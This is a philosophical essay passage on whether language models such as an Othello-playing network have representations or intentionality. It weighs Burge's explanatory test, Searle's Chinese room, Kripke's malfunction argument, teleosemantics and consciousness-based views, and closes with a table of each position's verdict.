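Explanatory primitivists think the scientists who study a model have to find out whether it represents anything. Burge's standard is whether they can fully explain what the model does without the notion of accuracy, as we can with a thermometer.

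We can explain the same system at several levels, so Shevlin thinks it is often too quick to dismiss representation in a language model by pointing to how the model works. Shevlin calls this "architectural debunking". Some people think, for example, that a language model obviously represents nothing because it is just predicting words or multiplying numbers. But psychologists would still need the notion of an illusion even if they had an account of a person's vision that mentioned only cells and chemicals.

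Suppose the Othello model gives a high probability to an illegal move. Researchers find that its internal state registers the disc on square D3 as black when the disc is white, and when they correct the state, the illegal move becomes unlikely. In another game, the state is right about every square, but one of the model's narrow rules still leads it to an illegal move. We could say that the model was wrong about the board only in the first game, which is a useful distinction because the two faults need different repairs. But we could draw the same distinction by saying that the state failed to match the disc, as a thermometer might fail to match the temperature, so Burge would want more than this before calling the state a representation.

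Psychologists group different patterns of light by what they make people perceive, and researchers could group the Othello model's inputs similarly. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a probe can read the colour of D3 in the same way after each of them. This resembles perceptual constancy, except that the list of moves determines the colour of D3, while the light from Anna's cup doesn't determine the cup's colour. Anna's visual system can therefore work as it always does and still be wrong, but a wrong state in the network means that it has failed to work out something its input determines.

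A model that reads ordinary text is in a position more like Anna's. If she tells a chatbot that the milk is gone when Ben has only moved it behind the juice, the model may process her message without error and still end up in the same state as if the message were true. If researchers could explain the model's behaviour only by grouping together all the states that are correct if the milk is gone, whatever words produced them, they would have Burge's kind of reason to attribute accuracy conditions to the model. The finding that a model uses the same core features in English, French and Chinese is some evidence that such a grouping is needed, though grouping states by how people talk about milk might explain the behaviour equally well.

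Burge's focus on perception counts less against representation in a model trained only on text than one might expect. Constancies are his test for *perceptual* representation, and the model perceives nothing because it has no senses. It would follow that the model represents nothing only if representing required the ability to perceive. A person who lost all her senses could presumably still think about milk, so a thinker needn't be able to perceive now. Unlike the model, she perceived things in the past, but so did the people who wrote its training text. We would need a further argument that their perceptions can't play the same part for the model as her earlier ones do for her.

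### Why bruteness doesn't favour brains

If metaphysical primitivists are right, even a complete description of a machine's parts wouldn't entail that the machine represented anything. The same would be true of a brain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by Leibniz that people might use to argue that machines don't think. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would see parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain a perception. But the entry notes that a visitor inside an enlarged brain would see only squirts of chemicals. The thought experiment is therefore no more evidence against thinking in machines than against thinking in people.

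Metaphysical primitivists who want to say anything about AI need *linking laws*, which state which physical systems represent what. Here are two simplified candidates:

- **Organisation law:** A state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature and the system uses this information in a certain way.
- **Brain law:** A state represents a feature of the world if it meets the same conditions and belongs to a living nervous system.

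The two laws give the same results for every person and every animal with a nervous system, but they can give different results for the Othello model. We can't infer which law is true from the claim that representation is basic, just as we can't infer which particles have electric charge from the claim that charge is basic.

### What could count as evidence for a linking law

Physicists can tell which particles are charged because charged particles move differently from uncharged ones. If primitive content had its own effects, scientists could look for those too. They would be unlikely to find any in a digital computer, where each step follows from the previous one and the design of the circuits, apart from faults and deliberate randomness. Primitivists who think that content has physical effects of its own therefore have a reason to deny that computers have content. But they would also have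 to expect a gap in the physical causes of Anna's movements, and there is no sign of one.

If content has no effects of its own, experiments on people can't show whether it depends on the neurons themselves or only on their organisation. People can report what they are thinking while a scanner records their brains, and many such reports might support detailed laws about which human brain states go with which thoughts. But if surgeons one day replaced some of a person's neurons with electronic parts that do exactly the same job, that person would give the same reports whether or not the neurons themselves mattered.

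In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) gives two reasons why we naturally attribute intentionality to dogs and apes: we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that their bodies are made of the same kind of stuff as ours. Both reasons are sensible, but they always occur together in animals, so animals can't show us whether both are necessary. Chatbots give us the first reason but not the second. Searle thinks we would also attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved like a person, but would stop when we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour. A defender of the organisation law would ask why that discovery should change our minds.

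Our inclination to see minds in things isn't a reliable guide either. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that viewers of a classic animation by Heider and Simmel saw pursuit, conflict and fear in moving triangles and circles. People also attributed understanding and empathy to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. Freire and colleagues add that improving a chatbot's conversation could just strengthen this effect.

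The remaining consideration, simplicity, slightly favours the organisation law, unless there is an independent argument that organisation can't be enough. The law applies whatever a system is made of, and scientists usually avoid adding restrictions to a law without evidence for them.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument is an attempt to provide one. He was arguing against some researchers' claim that programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale understood the stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people can tell that he didn't, and Schank's programs could answer questions like this too.

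Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out of the room in response to others, and he identifies all of them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the symbols he passes out answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument roughly like this:

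1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't depend on the details of the program, so it also applies to language models. To run one by hand, Searle would have to do billions of multiplications for each word, but he wouldn't learn any Chinese by doing them.

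**The systems reply** is that Searle is part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". He adds that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, so the reply may imply that stomachs understand too.

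David Cole and Ned Block object that memorising the rules wouldn't make Searle identical with the system. His head might then contain two minds, one that understands only English and one that understands only Chinese. Cole points out that people might ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't be Searle's, since they wouldn't depend on his memories or beliefs. Searle's failure to understand Chinese therefore doesn't show that nobody in the room understands it.

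Searle can fairly reply that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, which can't settle whether good answers are enough for a mind. But he offered the Chinese room as a proof that programs are never enough, so he needs to rule out the second mind, and his own failure to understand Chinese doesn't rule it out.

**The robot reply** is that a program alone isn't enough, so the computer should be put in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. To him they are just more symbols, so he concludes that the robot has no intentional states.

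Searle's answer to the robot reply doesn't work against causal and teleosemantic theories. On those theories, the frog's detector represents something because of its causes or its history, and nothing inside the frog has to know about either. We should likewise expect that a part of the robot wouldn't know where its symbols come from. Searle correctly observes that the robot reply gives up the claim that running a program is enough. But Millikan doesn't make that claim, since on her theory two computers running the same program could represent different things if they had different histories. The Chinese room therefore doesn't refute the view that the Othello model's training makes it represent the board.

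### Intrinsic and observer-relative intentionality

Searle also argues that whether something has a mind must be *intrinsic* to it. If having a mind depended on how observers treated things, anyone could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them. A thermostat has only *observer-relative* intentionality. We say that it "perceives" the temperature because we use it for our own purposes, and Searle thinks the same is true of computers.

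On what Shevlin calls the "roleplay" view, a chatbot's apparent beliefs, like Hamlet's, exist only in a fiction that people find useful or enjoyable. He objects that roleplay normally needs an underlying agent to play the role, as an actor plays Hamlet, and that the view includes no account of what plays the chatbot's role.

The distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative intentionality is useful, but it doesn't tell us which kind a given machine has. Searle thinks computers have only observer-relative intentionality because their symbols have shapes but no meaning. Yet a person's neurons also seem to have no meaning if we describe only their electrical activity. Searle answers that brains have causal powers that produce intentionality, and that a program doesn't give a machine those powers.

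Searle's view gives little support to a primitivist who wants the brain law, because he thinks intentionality has a biological explanation. He thinks it is an empirical question whether Martians with very different brains could have intentionality, just as it is an empirical question whether some other chemistry could carry out photosynthesis. Even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that running a program isn't enough for intentionality, not that neurons are necessary.

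### Kripke's machine that fell from the sky

Kripke raises a more basic problem by questioning whether a machine's physical states even determine which program it is running. He sketched his argument in a footnote to his book on Wittgenstein and developed it in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains from a transcript.

Every physical machine sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so no machine's actual answers fit addition perfectly. We still say that a calculator adds, because it would give the right sums if it didn't malfunction. But to malfunction is to fail to do what one is *supposed* to do, and a physical description of a machine doesn't include what it is supposed to do. The same machine might be malfunctioning as an adder but working perfectly as a machine that runs some other program. Jeff Buechner describes the resulting circle in *Not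 Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011). To find out which function a machine computes, we need to know how it would behave ideally, but we can't know that without already knowing which function it computes.

We usually escape the circle by appealing to the designer. *Functions From Regulation* (2004) gives the example of a stapler that won't staple, which is defective because somebody designed it to staple. Kripke points out that a machine that fell from the sky would have no designer to consult. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that having to ask the programmer only confirms that nothing in the machine settles the matter.

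### Whether training can replace the designer

Suppose Anna trains a small network to add whole numbers from 0 to 56. She trains it on 3,000 of the 3,249 possible pairs and tests it on the other 249, and it gets every answer right. Then she asks it for 68 plus 57, and it answers 112, the largest sum in its training (56 plus 56).

If the network is adding, this is a mistake. But it might be computing *capped addition*, which gives the ordinary sum up to 112 and gives 112 for anything larger. All 3,249 answers fit both addition and capped addition. Unlike quaddition, capped addition has practical uses. Photo-editing software can use a version of it to brighten a picture, because no pixel can go above the maximum brightness. Anna wanted an adder, so the network's answer is wrong by her standard. If Ben had trained an identical network for a photo editor, the same answer might be right by his.

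Training can set some standards without a designer's intentions. Suppose the network's training included 2 plus 2, but a faulty chip later makes it answer 7 when Anna asks for that sum. The network has its present weights partly because they made it answer 4. On a teleosemantic view, this is enough to make answering 7 a malfunction, whatever anyone now wants from the network.

Kripke could object that Anna chose the answers she used in training, so the standard still comes from her. But a network can also learn to predict tomorrow's temperature, and then the weather determines which predictions count as errors. Someone still chose to train the network this way, but natural selection sets a similar standard for frogs without anyone choosing it.

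It is less clear that training determines the correct answer to 68 plus 57, because nothing in the training favoured 125 over 112. Looking inside the network might help. If it adds column by column and stops at 112 only because it has no room for larger answers, we would naturally say that it adds but has reached its limit. Kripke would ask why stopping at 112 isn't part of the procedure.

*Computational Intention* describes someone who finds an unfamiliar program on a piece of paper, runs it on various inputs and hypothesizes that it computes the greatest common divisor. The definition of that function is then a theory of what the program does, not a standard it has to meet. Researchers can form a theory of a trained network in the same way, but if the theory predicts 125 and the network answers 112, the theory is wrong and the network hasn't made a mistake. So a description of what a network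 does can't replace a designer as the source of a standard unless something else, such as the network's training history, makes some of its answers mistakes.

In another reply to Kripke, *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argues that a minor addition to the standard account of computing lets it avoid Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. Burgess asks how Kripke would answer a defence based on Lewis's idea that some functions are objectively more natural than others, although Burgess himself finds the idea incredible. If Lewis is right, the network might compute addition because addition is more natural than capped addition. The same reply would then be available for both machines and people.

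Kripke's argument doesn't favour brains over machines either. Anna's brain had no human designer, and Burgess points out that even if a god designed our brains, we would have to know what that god intended. Burgess also says that we can ask a person what they are doing but can't ask a machine. We can now ask a chatbot, and it will probably answer that it is adding, but we would have to know what it means by "adding". Burgess recognises that a person's answer raises the same problem. If Anna's meaning addition is a primitive state, the sceptic is wrong about her, but we would still need a linking law to show that a machine can't be in the same state.

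The board-square state in the Othello model avoids part of the problem because the board is small and every game ends, so there are finitely many cases to settle. But the training games are a tiny fraction of the possible games, so training may not have determined what counts as an error in some rare positions.

### If original intentionality requires consciousness

The phenomenal intentionality theory gives a different reason to distinguish brains from machines. On its moderate and strong versions, a language model that isn't conscious has no original intentionality, however well its states track the world. The weak version doesn't settle whether such a model has any.

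Defenders of the moderate version would disagree about whether an unconscious model's states could still have derived content:

- Searle would say no if the model is incapable of consciousness, because none of its states could then become conscious.
- Horgan and Tienson would also say no, because the model has no conscious states for its other states to interact with.
- Kriegel might say yes, because his ideal interpreter only has to be possible. Unless he limits derived content to the states of conscious beings, the Othello model's state could be about a black disc in much the way that Anna's note is about milk.

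If a model were conscious, we would still have to find out what its experiences were like before we could tell what they represented. We might use a probe to find that a model's state corresponds to the word "blue" and still not know what it was like for the model to be in that state. Its experience might represent something unrelated to colour.

### A conscious copyist

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that consciousness wouldn't be enough for a language model to mean anything by its words. He imagines someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copyist is conscious and draws each sign deliberately, but the signs mean nothing to the copyist, even though an Egyptologist could read them.

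Krzanowski uses the example to distinguish two kinds of intentionality. *Procedural intentionality* is being directed towards a goal, such as drawing the next sign correctly. *Semantic intentionality* belongs to states such as beliefs, which can be true or false for the system itself. He thinks a conscious model might have the procedural kind without the semantic kind. To mean something, it would also need what he calls epistemic commitment, which involves being answerable to how things are and being able, in principle, to recognise its own mistakes.

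The example shows that someone can consciously produce meaningful signs without understanding them, but not that a conscious being could lack semantic intentionality altogether. The copyist still has it, since she sees the shape of each sign and may believe, truly or falsely, that she has copied it well. A defender of the phenomenal theory could therefore accept the example and say that a conscious model would represent something, though perhaps only patterns in text.

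Krzanowski also objects to the idea that models inherit meaning from human writing. He argues that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense, so fluency comes from statistical patterns, not understanding. This is a good argument against inferring understanding from fluency. But a model trained on nonsense may work differently inside from one trained on sense. If researchers had trained the Othello model on random lists of squares, keeping track of the discs wouldn't have helped it predict the next item, and nothing in its training would have led it to develop its board states.

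Krzanowski accepts that a sufficiently complex system might acquire epistemic commitment, but thinks present language models have no mechanism for it. To test this claim, we would have to know what such a mechanism does. If it only has to detect and correct errors, fine-tuning a model on programs that fail when they contain mistakes might help produce one. If the system must also *take* itself to be wrong, we need an account of that attitude, which is itself about something. He doesn't provide one, so his condition leaves the original question about representation unanswered.

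### Verdicts on one board square

Suppose a probe finds that a state of the Othello model registers the disc on D3 as black, and an intervention confirms that the model uses this state. The positions then give these verdicts:

| Position | Does the state represent a black disc on D3? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual primitivism | No verdict | A discovery about which property the concept picks out |
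| Explanatory primitivism (Burge) | Yes, if the best explanation of the model needs accuracy conditions | An equally good explanation that mentions only correlation and calculation |
| Metaphysical primitivism | No verdict without a linking law | Evidence for a law that covers machines |
| Causal theories | Unsettled between the disc and the written moves | A test in which the written moves and the real disc disagree |
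| Teleosemantics (Millikan) | Probably, because tracking the disc helped the model to predict legal moves | Evidence that training preserved the state for some other reason |
| Structural correspondence (Shea) | Probably, if the match with the board explains the model's success | Evidence that the model succeeds without using the match |
| Interpretationism (Dennett) | Yes, if treating the model as a player with beliefs about the board predicts its moves well | Finding that such predictions often fail, or that its design predicts its moves just as easily |
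| Egan | Only as a useful gloss on a calculation | A change in what researchers want to explain |
| Searle | No, only to the people who interpret it | Evidence that the hardware has the relevant causal powers of a brain |
| Kripke's argument about machines | The machine's physical states alone don't settle it | A standard for malfunction that doesn't depend on a designer |
| Phenomenal theory (moderate) | Not originally, though perhaps in a derived way | Evidence that the model has experiences that present the disc |
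| Krzanowski | No, even if the model is conscious | A mechanism that gives the model epistemic commitment |
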